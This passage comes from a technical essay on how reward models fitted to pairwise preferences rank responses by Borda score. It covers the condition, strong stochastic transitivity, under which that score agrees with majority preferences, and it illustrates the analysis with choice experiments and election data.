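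Halpern and colleagues report that other losses share this failure with the logistic loss. In 2024, Ge and colleagues proved that for every loss in a broad family, some combination of features and judges makes a fitted linear reward reverse a unanimous preference. Hollender and Kraiczy later extended the result to richer classes of reward. These are existence proofs, so they don't establish how often reversals occur in practice. A large neural network comes closer to the unrestricted case on the responses in its data, but it still shares parameters across prompts and responses.

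### Majority labels

Developers sometimes collect several judgements of each pair and keep only the majority's choice. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent systems treat disagreement as noise in this way. The theorem still applies, but to different probabilities. If the majority label is always correct, every preference probability above 1/2 becomes 1 and every one below 1/2 becomes 0. A response's score is then the share of opponents it beats by majority, which is its Copeland score.

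For the ten judges, A beats B and C, and B beats C, so the ranking changes from B, A, C to A, B, C. No finite best fit exists because A now always wins. With a uniform μ and a weighted penalty of λ = 0.1, the fitted rewards are 1.13 for A, 0 for B and −1.13 for C.

In practice the majority comes from a small sample of judges, so the result can depend on how many there are. Suppose the judges come from a large population with the same preference probabilities. With three judges per comparison, the majority prefers A to B, and A to C, 64.8% of the time, and B to C 97.2% of the time. B still leads, with a score of 0.608 against 0.599. With five judges per comparison, the figures rise to 68.3% and 99.1%, and A leads by 0.622 to 0.603. Adding two judges per comparison would therefore change the fitted reward's top-ranked response from B to A.

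An and colleagues propose changing the loss instead of the labels, using smooth losses intended to reproduce Copeland's rule and Kemeny's rule, which chooses the ranking that disagrees with the fewest individual judgements. Their main proof for the Copeland loss covers only a single pair, and they show with the logistic loss that results for one pair need not hold for many. As their Copeland loss approaches a step function and its penalty vanishes, the loss from overruling a majority becomes proportional to the size of that majority, so minimising the total over all pairs is Kemeny's criterion, not Copeland's.

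### New responses and new opponents

The loss doesn't depend on the reward of a response that μ never produces, so the theorem doesn't determine that reward. For example, if the comparisons contain only B and C, the fitted reward of B is 2.20 higher than that of C, but the data give no information about A. A neural network will still assign A some reward, based on A's resemblance to B and C.

Researchers can fill this gap by comparing A with draws from μ. If B and C are equally common, A's score is 0.6. The matching reward solves f(t) = 0.6, which gives t of about 1.63 when C has a reward of 0. This puts A between C and B, the same order as their scores (0.3 for C, 0.6 for A and 0.7 for B).

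A reward fitted under μ may not rank even familiar responses by their win rate against another distribution. The fit with a uniform μ ranks B first, but against a distribution that returns A 50% of the time, B 40% and C 10%, B wins 49% of comparisons and A wins 55%. If the Bradley–Terry model were true, the same response would have the highest win rate against both distributions.

Training can also change the opponents. With a fitted reward r and a penalty weight of 1, the best policy is proportional to π_ref(y) e^(r(y)). If the reference policy returns the ten judges' three responses equally often, the new policy returns A 40% of the time, B 46% and C 14%. If the developers then collect a second round of comparisons from the new policy, C makes up less than a quarter of the opponents, so A scores higher than B (0.56 to 0.52). A reward fitted to the new data therefore puts A first, even though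 the judges' preferences haven't changed.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on comparisons without fitting a separate reward. It uses τ log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) in place of the reward, and under the conditions of the theorem, this quantity also ranks responses by their Borda scores. Wills and colleagues caution that a higher ratio π(y)/π_ref(y) doesn't imply a higher probability π(y). In the example above, if the reference policy had returned A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, B's probability would have grown by the largest factor, 1.38, but the new policy would still return A 60% of the time and B only 28%.

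Pukdee and colleagues studied how well rewards carry over from one dataset to another. They trained simple reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four datasets, then tested them all on comparisons from UltraFeedback, one of the four. The model trained on UltraFeedback predicted 82.2% of the test labels. The one trained on SHP predicted 78.4%, and those trained on two datasets that emphasise safety predicted 74.0% and 74.8%. The last two also had the lowest "connectivity", which is low when two reward functions can differ on the test responses but look almost the same on the training pairs.

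The test labels came from another reward model, which gives each response a single number, so they contain no cycles or disagreement between judges. The lower accuracy therefore reflects poor coverage of the test responses rather than a change in the Borda ranking. With human judges, both problems could occur at once.

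## When does the score always agree with the majority ordering?

The score agrees with the majority ordering under every sampling distribution exactly when the judges' preferences satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. Suppose x at least ties with y in a majority vote, and y at least ties with z. Strong stochastic transitivity then requires x to beat z at least as often as x beats y, and at least as often as y beats z. All Bradley–Terry models satisfy this, and so do many preferences that no Bradley–Terry reward can reproduce. But people's choices often violate it, especially when some options are easier to compare than others.

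### Comparing two responses one opponent at a time

The difference between the scores of two responses is

B_μ(x) − B_μ(y) = Σ_z μ(z) [P(x≻z) − P(y≻z)].

Each bracket compares how x and y do against the same opponent, and μ sets that opponent's weight. x row-dominates y if it does at least as well as y against every opponent, meaning each entry in x's row of the preference matrix is at least as large as the entry in the same column of y's row. In that case no bracket is negative, so x scores at least as high as y for every μ.

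No condition weaker than row dominance gives this guarantee. If y does better than x against some opponent w, then y scores higher when μ always samples w, because the scores of x and y are then P(x≻w) and P(y≻w).

A response never loses a majority vote to one that it row-dominates. If x row-dominates y, then x does at least as well as y against every possible opponent, including y itself, so P(x≻y) ≥ P(y≻y) = 1/2.

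The reverse doesn't hold. Among the ten judges, A beats B but doesn't row-dominate it, because B does better than A against C. Both A and B row-dominate C, so C can't outscore either under any μ.

### The main result

The theorem says that the following two statements are equivalent:

- Whenever P(x≻y) is at least 1/2, B_μ(x) is at least B_μ(y) for every μ.
- The preference probabilities satisfy strong stochastic transitivity.

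By the argument above, the first statement means that x row-dominates y whenever P(x≻y) ≥ 1/2. Choice theorists call this property weak substitutability. Donald Davidson and Jacob Marschak proved in 1959 that it is equivalent to strong stochastic transitivity. Ryan (2016), in *Representation of Binary Choice Probabilities. Part I*, gives a version of their proof that also allows probabilities of 0 and 1.

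First assume strong stochastic transitivity, and suppose that P(x≻y) ≥ 1/2. For any opponent z, there are three cases:

- If P(y≻z) ≥ 1/2, the condition applied to x, y and z gives P(x≻z) ≥ P(y≻z).
- If P(y≻z) < 1/2 and P(x≻z) ≥ 1/2, the same inequality is immediate.
- If both probabilities are below 1/2, then z beats x, and x at least ties with y. The condition applied to z, x and y gives P(z≻y) ≥ P(z≻x). Subtracting both sides from 1 gives P(x≻z) ≥ P(y≻z) again.

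So x row-dominates y, and its score is at least as high for every μ.

Now assume weak substitutability, and suppose that P(x≻y) and P(y≻z) are both at least 1/2. Since x at least ties with y, x does at least as well as y against z, so P(x≻z) ≥ P(y≻z). Since y at least ties with z, y does at least as well as z against x, so P(y≻x) ≥ P(z≻x), or equivalently P(x≻z) ≥ P(x≻y). Together the two inequalities are strong stochastic transitivity.

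*Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* (2026) proves that, under strong stochastic transitivity, a Condorcet winner has the highest score against a uniformly drawn opponent. This is a special case of the theorem, which covers the whole ordering and every opponent distribution.

### Strict agreement and ties

"At least" leaves room for ties, and two small matrices from Ryan show what can happen. In the first, X beats Y, X beats Z and Y beats Z, each with probability 4/6:

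| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **X** | 3/6 | 4/6 | 4/6 |
| **Y** | 2/6 | 3/6 | 4/6 |
| **Z** | 2/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 |

Each row dominates the rows below it, so strong stochastic transitivity holds. But Y and Z each beat X a third of the time, so they have the same score if the opponent is always X, even though two-thirds of the judges prefer Y to Z.

This kind of tie disappears once μ includes either of the two responses. When x and y are themselves the opponents, each bracket in the difference equals P(x≻y) − 1/2, and under strong stochastic transitivity the other brackets can't be negative. If P(x≻y) ≥ 1/2, it follows that

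B_μ(x) − B_μ(y) ≥ [μ(x) + μ(y)] [P(x≻y) − 1/2].

If μ gives every response a positive probability, then whenever a strict majority prefers one response to another, the preferred response therefore has a strictly higher score. With a uniform μ, the scores in Ryan's first matrix are 0.611, 0.500 and 0.389.

The second matrix shows why the theorem has to include majority ties:

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
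| **X** | 6/12 | 9/12 | 8/12 |
| **Y** | 3/12 | 6/12 | 6/12 |
| **Z** | 4/12 | 6/12 | 6/12 |

Here X beats both of the others, while Y and Z tie. No μ reverses a strict majority, but Z does slightly better than Y against X, so Z has the higher score whenever X is a possible opponent. Strong stochastic transitivity also fails, because X beats Y with probability 0.75 and Y ties with Z, yet X beats Z with probability only 0.667. An analyst who lets the score break majority ties needs the condition only for triples in which x strictly beats y and y strictly beats z. The proof above then works with "more than 1/2" replacing "at least 1/2" in the assumptions.

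For the score to match the majority ordering exactly under every μ, ties included, the preferences have to meet a stronger condition. P(x≻y) must be at least 1/2 exactly when P(x≻z) ≥ P(y≻z), for every single opponent z. Tversky and Russo proved in 1969 that this is equivalent to simple scalability, which means that

P(x≻y) = F(u(x), u(y))

for some utility u and some function F that strictly increases in u(x) and strictly decreases in u(y). The utility is easy to find, because the win rate against any one fixed opponent will do. Some authors, including Tversky and Russo themselves and He and Natenzon, in *Moderate Utility*, reserve the name "strong" transitivity for this stricter condition. Ryan's first matrix satisfies strong stochastic transitivity in the usual sense but not in theirs.

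### From Bradley–Terry to transitive majorities

Simple scalability is one of several conditions weaker than the Bradley–Terry model. Each condition in the table follows from the one above it, and the last column gives preferences that satisfy that row's condition but not the one above.

| Condition | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | P(x≻y) = σ(r(x) − r(y)) | |
| Reward difference | P(x≻y) = F(r(x) − r(y)), F strictly increasing | Thurstone's model with rewards 0, 1 and 2 |
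| Simple scalability | P(x≻y) = F(u(x), u(y)), F strictly monotone in each argument | Four responses described below |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | If x at least ties with y and y with z, P(x≻z) is at least the larger of P(x≻y) and P(y≻z) | Ryan's first matrix |
| Weak stochastic transitivity | If x at least ties with y and y with z, x at least ties with z | The ten judges |

In the Thurstone example, the middle response beats the lowest with probability 0.841, and the highest beats the middle one with the same probability. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the highest would then beat the lowest with probability 0.966, but under Thurstone's model the probability is 0.977.

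Ryan (2019), in *Stochastic Expected Utility for Binary Choice*, separates simple scalability from dependence on a reward difference. When u(x) is at least u(y), his example sets

P(x≻y) = 1/2 + ½ u(x)² (u(x) − u(y)).

If responses a, b, c and d have utilities 1, 7/8, 1/2 and 0, then a beats b with probability 0.5625, and c beats d with the same probability. If win probabilities depended only on reward differences, the gap between a and b would equal the gap between c and d. The gap between a and c would then equal the gap between b and d, so a would beat c exactly as often as b beats d. But a beats c with probability 0.75, and b beats d with probability 0.835. This argument applies to any choice of rewards, so a strictly increasing rescaling of u can't remove the mismatch.

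Preferences of this general kind can arise when judges care about more than one thing. In *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons*, Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) imagine four cars that run 20, 18, 12 and 6 kilometres on a litre of fuel, with comfort decreasing in the same order. Buyers always choose the more economical car if the difference is at least 10 kilometres per litre, and otherwise compare comfort. The first car beats the second with probability 6/8 and the third with probability 7/8, the third beats the fourth with probability 5/8, and the second always beats the fourth. Since the first car beats the second more often than the third beats the fourth, any reward would need a larger gap between the first and second cars than between the third and fourth. It would then also need a larger gap between the first and third than between the second and fourth.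 But the first beats the third less often than the second beats the fourth, so no reward can reproduce these probabilities. Strong stochastic transitivity still holds, so the score never reverses a majority among these cars.

A group of judges who disagree can also satisfy the condition. Under the Mallows model, a judge's ranking becomes less likely with each pair it orders differently from a shared reference ranking. Chen, Feng and Yu (2024) prove in *Carrot and Stick* that this model satisfies a strict form of strong stochastic transitivity. Suppose the reference ranking is A, B, C and each reversed pair halves a ranking's probability. Then A beats B with probability 0.667, B beats C with the same probability, and A beats C with probability 0.762. Given the first two probabilities, the Bradley–Terry model would put the third at 0.8, but the score still ranks the responses A, B, C for every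 μ that gives each of them some weight.

The ten judges' rankings don't scatter around a single ranking in this way. Their majorities are transitive, but P(A≻C) is 0.6, and strong stochastic transitivity requires at least 0.9.

### Rankings that do not depend on the opponents

When one response in every pair row-dominates the other, the score ranks each pair the same way under every μ, apart from ties, whether or not the majority agrees with that ranking. If neither x nor y row-dominated the other, x would do better against some opponent w and y against some other opponent v. Switching μ from always sampling w to always sampling v would then reverse their order.

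Peter Fishburn studied this property in 1973 under the name "weak independence". It holds when, for any x and y, if x does strictly better than y against one opponent, then x does at least as well as y against every other opponent. Strong stochastic transitivity implies weak independence, because under it, a response row-dominates any response it beats or ties. Weak independence prevents the score from reversing a strict majority, because if x beats y, then y can't row-dominate x, so x must row-dominate y.

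Weak independence and strong stochastic transitivity are equivalent unless the majority is tied between two different responses. Ryan's second matrix has such a tie, and it satisfies weak independence but not strong stochastic transitivity. Its rows are in order, with X first, Z second and Y last, but the majority is indifferent between Z and Y. Shah and colleagues define strong stochastic transitivity differently, requiring only that the responses can be ordered so that each row dominates the ones after it. For a finite list, their definition is equivalent to Fishburn's weak independence, so it admits Ryan's second matrix.

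Weak stochastic transitivity and weak independence do not imply each other. The ten judges have transitive majorities, but the rows for A and B cross. Conversely, suppose X ties with Y, Y ties with Z, and Z beats X with probability 0.6. Z's row dominates Y's, and Y's dominates X's, but weak stochastic transitivity fails because it would require X at least to tie with Z.

Even together, the two conditions don't imply strong stochastic transitivity. Ryan's second matrix satisfies both of them and still fails it.

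### When no number can represent the majorities

For a finite or countable set of responses, strong stochastic transitivity guarantees that some real-valued score represents the majority ordering exactly. B_μ is such a score if μ gives every response a positive probability. The set of finite-length texts is countable, so this result applies to them.

On an uncountable space, the guarantee can fail. Ryan reports that Fishburn constructed preferences that satisfy strong stochastic transitivity but have no utility that represents their majority ordering. As a simple example, suppose each response has two features, accuracy s and style t, each a number from 0 to 1. Every judge prefers the more accurate response and considers style only when the accuracy is exactly equal. The judges are unanimous and consistent, so strong stochastic transitivity holds.

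Suppose a function v represented these preferences. For each level of accuracy s, v(s, 1) would have to be greater than v(s, 0), which leaves an interval between them. These intervals couldn't overlap, because the more accurate response always ranks higher, so each would contain a different rational number. This is impossible, because there are uncountably many levels of accuracy but only countably many rational numbers.

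The score is consistent with the theorem here because it creates ties instead of reversals. With a uniform μ on the square, B_μ(s, t) is s, so two responses with accuracy 0.5 and styles 0.2 and 0.9 both score 0.5, although every judge prefers the second. Other choices of μ can separate some such pairs, but no μ can separate all of them. Simple scalability rules out this problem because its definition includes a utility.

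### Do people's choices satisfy the condition?

Whether the theorem applies to real judges is an empirical question, because their preferences may not satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. The economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen raised an early objection to this condition in 1958, and Luce and Suppes credit the statistician L. J. Savage with a version about a child who can't decide between a bicycle and a pony. The shop owner brings out a second bicycle, identical except for small improvements such as a bell. The child immediately prefers it to the plain one, but still can't decide between the better bicycle and the pony. If the plain bicycle and the pony tie, and the better bicycle always beats the plain one, strong stochastic transitivity requires the better bicycle always to beat the pony too.

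Tversky and Russo found the same pattern in judgements that have a correct answer. They showed prison inmates in Michigan many pairs of rectangles and asked which in each pair had the larger area. He and Natenzon describe three of the rectangles, one slightly larger than the other two, which were equal in area. The inmates chose the larger rectangle 85% of the time when the other rectangle had a similar shape, but only 67% of the time when the shapes were less alike. When they compared the two equal rectangles directly, they chose each half the time.

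This has the same form as Ryan's second matrix. When the opponent is drawn uniformly, the larger rectangle scores 0.673, the smaller one of similar shape scores 0.383, and the one of a different shape scores 0.443. The last two have the same area and tie in a direct vote. Their scores differ because people make more mistakes when comparing dissimilar shapes, so the rectangle of a different shape beats the larger one more often than the one of similar shape does.

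Experiments with money show a more serious problem. Soltani, De Martino and Camerer (2012) recorded thousands of choices by 21 male students at Caltech. For each student, they first adjusted a safer lottery and a riskier one until he chose each about half the time. They then compared both with several "decoy" lotteries. He and Natenzon describe two of these, one better than the safer lottery in both prize and probability and one worse in both. The two original lotteries won the following shares of their comparisons:

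| | Against the better decoy | Against the worse decoy |
|---|---|---|
| Safer lottery | 5% | 96% |
| Riskier lottery | 22% | 67% |

The safer lottery is easy to compare with either decoy, so it nearly always loses to the better decoy and beats the worse one. The riskier lottery's results against both are less decisive. If the opponents are these two decoys, the riskier lottery scores higher when the better decoy makes up more than 63% of the comparisons, and the safer lottery scores higher when that share is below 63%. The order of the two lotteries therefore depends on μ, so these choices violate even weak independence.

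The same pattern occurs outside human choice. Female túngara frogs choose mates by their calls, and Lea and Ryan (2015) observed hundreds of these choices using recorded calls that differed in speed and attractiveness. The frogs preferred call B to call A in 63% of trials, A to C in 84%, and B to C in 69%. Strong stochastic transitivity would require them to prefer B to C in at least 84% of trials.

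Researchers disagree about how common such failures are. He and Natenzon quote a 1992 review by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, which concluded that strong stochastic transitivity (SST) is "frequently violated", while weaker forms often hold. Shah and colleagues cite several studies that support SST, including one from 1997 in which Ballinger and Wilcox rejected every parametric model they tested but found that "SST usually survives scrutiny". The choice of options may explain part of the disagreement. Each violation described above involves one pair that is easy to compare and another that is hard, so an experiment with few such combinations would be unlikely to detect violations.

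Most of this evidence concerns repeated choices by individuals or by fairly uniform groups, so it probably overstates how often the condition holds for a varied pool of judges. Each of the ten judges, for example, satisfies strong stochastic transitivity, but the group doesn't.

### A moderate condition

The three cases just described satisfy a weaker condition called moderate transitivity. It requires that whenever x at least ties with y and y at least ties with z, either P(x≻z) is greater than the smaller of P(x≻y) and P(y≻z), or all three probabilities are equal. The condition holds for the frogs because 69% is greater than 63%. It fails for the ten judges because P(A≻C) only equals the smaller probability, 0.6, though a common version that allows equality does hold.

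He and Natenzon prove that preferences over a finite set are moderately transitive exactly when

P(x≻y) = F((u(x) − u(y))/d(x, y)),

where F is strictly increasing and d measures how different two options are. The measure d is a distance in the mathematical sense, so going from x to z directly is never longer than going through y. For a given difference in utility, similar options produce a more decisive result. In the bicycle example, the two bicycles are close together and the pony is far from both.

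If all distances between different options are equal, the formula depends only on the difference in reward, and the score must agree with the majority ordering. Otherwise the majority ordering still follows u, but the score also depends on d. Suppose y is very similar to a weak opponent z, and x is better than y but very different from z. Then y may beat z more often than x does, so y can score higher than x if μ often samples z.

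The three conditions differ in how restrictive they are. Suppose majorities prefer x to y, y to z and x to z, and no two of the probabilities P(x≻y), P(y≻z) and P(x≻z) are equal. There are six ways to order these probabilities by size. Weak transitivity allows all six, moderate transitivity allows four, and strong transitivity allows only the two in which P(x≻z) is the largest. With five responses, moderate transitivity allows fewer than one in 17 of the orders that weak transitivity allows.

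He and Natenzon take this as evidence that the moderate condition is useful for prediction. Shah and colleagues reach a less favourable conclusion about estimating the whole preference matrix from a single comparison of each pair. In the worst case, assuming strong stochastic transitivity gives nearly as accurate an estimate as assuming a parametric model such as Bradley–Terry, although the best estimate is much harder to compute. Assuming only moderate or weak transitivity is almost no better than assuming nothing.

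None of these violations implies that anyone is irrational. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences*, point out that even a majority cycle can come from a person whose ranking is consistent at every moment but changes from day to day. They propose a different test of consistency, the triangle inequality:

P(x≻y) + P(y≻z) − P(x≻z) ≤ 1.

In their example, an academic adviser chooses location A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time, and A over C 70% of the time. There is no majority cycle. But if she always had some consistent ranking in mind, she would rank A above B and B above C at least 80% of the time, and so would choose A over C at least that often. Regenwetter and colleagues reanalysed data from more than 20 studies of people and animals, many designed to produce intransitive choices, and found violations of the triangle inequality only about as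 often as expected by chance. Consistent rankings that vary between people or occasions can therefore explain much of the data, but they don't guarantee that the score agrees with the majorities. The ten judges satisfy the triangle inequality, as any group with fixed rankings must.

### Agreement under one sampling distribution

For a given μ, strong stochastic transitivity is sufficient but not necessary for the score to agree with the majorities. It is necessary only if the score has to agree with them under every μ. The frogs' choices violate it, but when the three calls are equally likely opponents, B scores 0.607, A 0.570 and C 0.323, which matches the majority ordering. A overtakes B only when C makes up more than about 46% of the opponents. The judges with ideal points on a line also violate the condition, but their score follows the majorities when μ is uniform.

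*Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) separates each result into a difference in merit and a cyclical remainder, which helps to measure how much more the condition demands than a uniform μ needs. Suppose the majority ordering of three responses is x, y, z, and measure each result by its margin, P − 1/2. With s for the score against a uniform opponent, the margins are

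- s(x) − s(y) + γ for x over y;
- s(y) − s(z) + γ for y over z;
- s(x) − s(z) − γ for x over z.

γ measures how cyclic the results are. The score agrees with the majorities if s(x) ≥ s(y) ≥ s(z). When γ is positive, strong stochastic transitivity is much stricter, requiring both neighbouring gaps in score to be at least 2γ. For the frogs, γ is 0.093 and the gap between B and A is 0.037, which is positive but far below the required 0.187. For the ten judges, γ is 0.133 but the margin of A over B is only 0.1, so the uniform score puts A 0.033 below B.

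A weaker condition is also enough for a developer who wants only the best response. If the Condorcet winner row-dominates every other response, it has the highest score for every μ, however the others compare. Suppose D beats X, Y and Z with probability 0.9 each, while X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X with probability 0.6 each. X, Y and Z form a cycle, so even weak stochastic transitivity fails. D still has the highest score for every μ because it does better than X, Y and Z against every possible opponent.

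## How far can the score depart from the majority ordering, and is that a fault?

The score can rank a Condorcet winner as low as second from last, but never last, and it never ranks a Condorcet loser first. In most political elections with ranked ballots, the Borda winner and the Condorcet winner are the same candidate. Whether the exceptions are faults depends on whether a group's choice should reflect only who wins each direct comparison or also the margin.

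### How B overtakes A

Among the ten judges, A loses its lead over B once C makes up more than a quarter of the opponents, because B does better against C. B's advantage against C comes from the judges who place C between A and B. Barberà and Bossert (2025), in *A Characterization of Black's Voting Rule*, compare two candidates' Borda scores by adding the number of voters who prefer one candidate to the other and the number of candidates those voters place in between. A has six supporters against B, and one of them places C in between, for a total of seven. B has four supporters, and all four place C in between, for a total of eight, so B leads the Borda count by one point.

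Other pairs have similar thresholds. Suppose x beats y with probability 1/2 + m, and y's average win rate against the remaining responses is g higher than x's. Then y overtakes x once the remaining responses make up more than m/(m + g) of the opponents. For the ten judges, m is 0.1 and g is 0.3, so the threshold is a quarter.

If every judge has a consistent ranking, g can't exceed 1/2 − m, because y gains on x only from judges who rank y above the opponent and the opponent above x, and all of those judges prefer y to x. The threshold is therefore at least 2m, the gap between the two sides of the vote. The score can't reverse a 60–40 majority if other responses make up no more than 20% of the opponents, or a 90–10 majority if they make up no more than 80%.

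With enough responses on the list, a response can lose even if a very large majority prefers it to the winner. Suppose nine of ten judges rank x first and y second, while the tenth ranks y first and x last. With 11 equally weighted responses, y wins the Borda count by 91 points to 90.

A real election had the same structure as the ten-judge example. *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data* (Fox and Bruyns, 2025) recounts the ballots from 421 American elections, including the 2022 race for District 6 of the Alaska House. Sarah Vance won that race with 52% of the first-place votes, ahead of Louis Flora and Ginger Bryant. If a missing preference counts as half a win for each side, Vance beats Flora with probability 0.532, but Flora beats Bryant with probability 0.724 and Vance beats Bryant with probability only 0.651. Flora's expected win rate therefore exceeds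 Vance's when Bryant makes up more than about 30% of the opponents. In an ordinary Borda count, Bryant makes up a third, and Flora wins by 92.5 points.

### What the score cannot do

There are limits to these reversals. The score can be written as a weighted sum of margins:

B_μ(x) = 1/2 + Σ_z μ(z)[P(x≻z) − 1/2].

If x is a Condorcet winner, every bracket is positive except the one for x itself, which is zero. The winner therefore scores above 1/2 unless μ always draws x, in which case it scores exactly 1/2. For a Condorcet loser the signs are reversed, so it scores below 1/2 unless μ always draws the loser.

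A Condorcet loser can't have the highest score. Unless μ always draws the loser, it scores below 1/2, and some other response must score at least 1/2 because that is the average score over μ. If μ always draws the loser, it scores exactly 1/2, but every other response beats it and scores more. A Condorcet winner scores at least 1/2, so it always outscores a Condorcet loser.

Fox and Bruyns credit Peter Fishburn and William Gehrlein with proving in 1976 that an ordinary Borda count can't elect a Condorcet loser. The result depends on Borda's equal steps between places. In one of Fox and Bruyns's examples, 15 voters rank three candidates:

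| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | X, Y, Z |
| 3 | X, Z, Y |
| 4 | Y, Z, X |
| 4 | Z, Y, X |

X loses to each of its two rivals, Y and Z, by eight votes to seven. If first, second and third place earn 4, 2 and 1 points, X still wins with 36 points, ahead of Y with 35 and Z with 34. If they earn 2, 1 and 0 points, X comes last with 14, behind Y with 16 and Z with 15.

The way incomplete ballots are scored can also reverse a majority. In a two-candidate race in San Leandro, California, 11,902 voters ranked Aguilar first and 11,358 ranked Thomas first. Some of them left the other candidate off the ballot. If a first place earns two points, a second place one and an unranked candidate nothing, Thomas wins by 30,286 to 30,226. Fox and Bruyns prove that this can't happen if the unranked candidates share the leftover points equally, which is the same as counting a missing preference as half a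 win.

A guarantee of 1/2 is weak, because many other responses may score higher. Suppose 51% of judges rank X first, then three similar responses in random order, then Z. The other 49% give the same ranking, except that they put X last. A majority ranks X first, so X is the Condorcet winner. Against an opponent drawn uniformly from these five responses, however, X scores 0.508, while each of the three similar responses scores 0.598. Only Z scores lower than X, at 0.198.

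A Condorcet winner can't come last. It scores above the average unless μ always draws it, and in that case it comes first. Baldwin's method uses this fact to find the Condorcet winner. It removes the candidate with the lowest Borda score, recalculates the scores among the remaining candidates, and repeats, so a Condorcet winner survives every round. For the ten judges, the method removes C first, and then A beats B by six votes to four.

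### Where the score cuts a cycle

When the majorities form a cycle, no ranking can agree with all of them. The score always gives a transitive order, possibly with ties, so it has to go against at least one majority. Suppose X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each with probability 0.7. Each response then scores

1/2 + 0.2 × (weight of the response it beats − weight of the response that beats it).

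With a uniform μ all three score 1/2. Other choices of μ break the tie:

| Weights of X, Y, Z | Score of X | Score of Y | Score of Z | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | All tied |
| 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.55 | Z, X, Y |
| 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 | X, Z, Y |

In the second row, μ often draws X, which raises Z's score because Z beats X. The resulting order respects two majorities and overrules the one for Y over Z. The last row overrules two majorities, since it also puts X above Z. Whoever chooses μ can produce any of the six possible orders by adjusting the weights, and so can decide which majorities to overrule without changing any judge's opinion.

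Cycles like this are rare in political elections, but one occurred in a 2021 race for the Minneapolis City Council. Voters preferred Yusra Arab to Cam Gordon, Gordon to Robin Worlobah, and Worlobah to Arab. Worlobah won under the city's instant-runoff system, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first-place votes. All five versions of the Borda count that Fox and Bruyns tested choose Arab.

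### How often the two winners coincide

*Probability calculations under the IAC hypothesis* (2012) gives exact figures for three candidates and very many voters, assuming that every division of the voters among the six possible rankings is equally likely. When a Condorcet winner exists, the Borda count elects that candidate with probability 41/45, or 91.1%. Plurality voting, which counts only first places, does so 88.1% of the time. Even the best scale of points reaches only about 92.5%.

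Fox and Bruyns found a higher rate in real elections. Boehmer and Schaar (2022), in *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections*, found a lower one in elections they built from sports results, music charts and rankings of cities and universities, each with 15 candidates and 30 voters.

| Data | Elections with a Condorcet winner | Borda elects that winner |
|---|---|---|
| Model with three candidates and many voters | 93.8% | 91.1% |
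| 421 American elections (Fox and Bruyns) | 99.5% | 96.9% |
| Sports, charts and other rankings (Boehmer and Schaar) | 86% | 88% |

The 96.9% figure is for the version that shares leftover points equally. The other four versions range from 94.5% to 97.4%. In Boehmer and Schaar's data, the rate falls to 77% for elections built from Formula 1 races, and only 37% of the elections built from city rankings have a Condorcet winner.

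Several of the disagreements in the American elections were close. In the 2021 Democratic primary for Queens borough president, Donovan Richards beat Elizabeth Crowley by 1,069 ballots out of 195,096, and all five Borda counts reverse that result. The Borda count can also agree with majority preferences when the official method does not. In Alaska's special election for the US House in August 2022, majorities preferred Nick Begich to each of the other candidates, but Mary Peltola won by instant runoff. All five Borda counts choose Begich.

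Fox and Bruyns also checked how often the winner depends on which losing candidates are on the ballot. Removing a losing candidate is equivalent to dividing all of that candidate's weight in μ among the others. In 4.3% of the 396 elections with ten or fewer candidates, removing one or more losers changes the Borda winner.

These elections had many voters and usually few serious candidates, but a prompt has many possible responses and few judges. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, study that situation, assuming that each judge ranks the responses independently and at random. The probability that a Condorcet winner exists then approaches zero as the number of responses n grows. Up to logarithmic factors, it falls like 1/√n with three judges and like 1/n with four or any larger even number.

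Random rankings are an extreme assumption, because people usually agree that some responses are bad. Small groups with real preferences often have a Condorcet winner. *BallotRank* (2026) reports that one exists in 73.6% of 22,309 polls from a free online voting service. The polls with a Condorcet winner averaged nine options and 33 ballots.

### One label per comparison

Developers rarely ask several people about the same pair of responses. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that this helps explain why reward-based training works well even though it can overrule majorities. With only one label per pair, every recorded preference is 0 or 1. If one response wins all its recorded comparisons, the fitted reward ranks it first. When several people label the same pair, Xiao and colleagues recommend keeping only the majority's choice, which leads to Copeland's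 rule.

However, this guarantee applies to the recorded labels, which may have a different Condorcet winner from the judges. Suppose researchers ask one randomly drawn judge about each pair in the ten-judge example. A wins both of its comparisons with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and B wins both of its comparisons with probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. C wins both with probability 0.04, and the labels form a cycle with probability 0.24. So A, the judges' Condorcet winner, is no more likely than B to be the Condorcet winner of the recorded labels.

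With many responses, having one label per pair again gives the Borda count. A response's expected share of recorded wins is its average preference probability, whether each pair has one label or a thousand. If a dataset contained thousands of paraphrases of A, B and C in equal numbers, almost every paraphrase of B would win more comparisons than almost every paraphrase of A. The fitted reward would follow the majorities in the labels and still rank B's paraphrases above A's.

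### Should the majority decide?

Condorcet's principle is that a candidate who beats every other candidate should win. Borda's supporters, as Barberà and Bossert describe them, reply that a candidate's total votes across all pairwise contests matter more.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) sides with Condorcet on language models. In its example, two people rank three colours red, green, blue, and three rank them blue, red, green. A majority ranks blue first, but red wins the Borda count with seven points to blue's six and green's two. The paper considers this result counterintuitive and argues that the model should answer "blue".

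Their second objection concerns green, which nobody ranks first. Without green on the list, blue beats red by three votes to two. Adding green reverses the result, although nobody has changed their mind about red and blue. This violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires the group's ranking of two options to depend only on how people rank those two.

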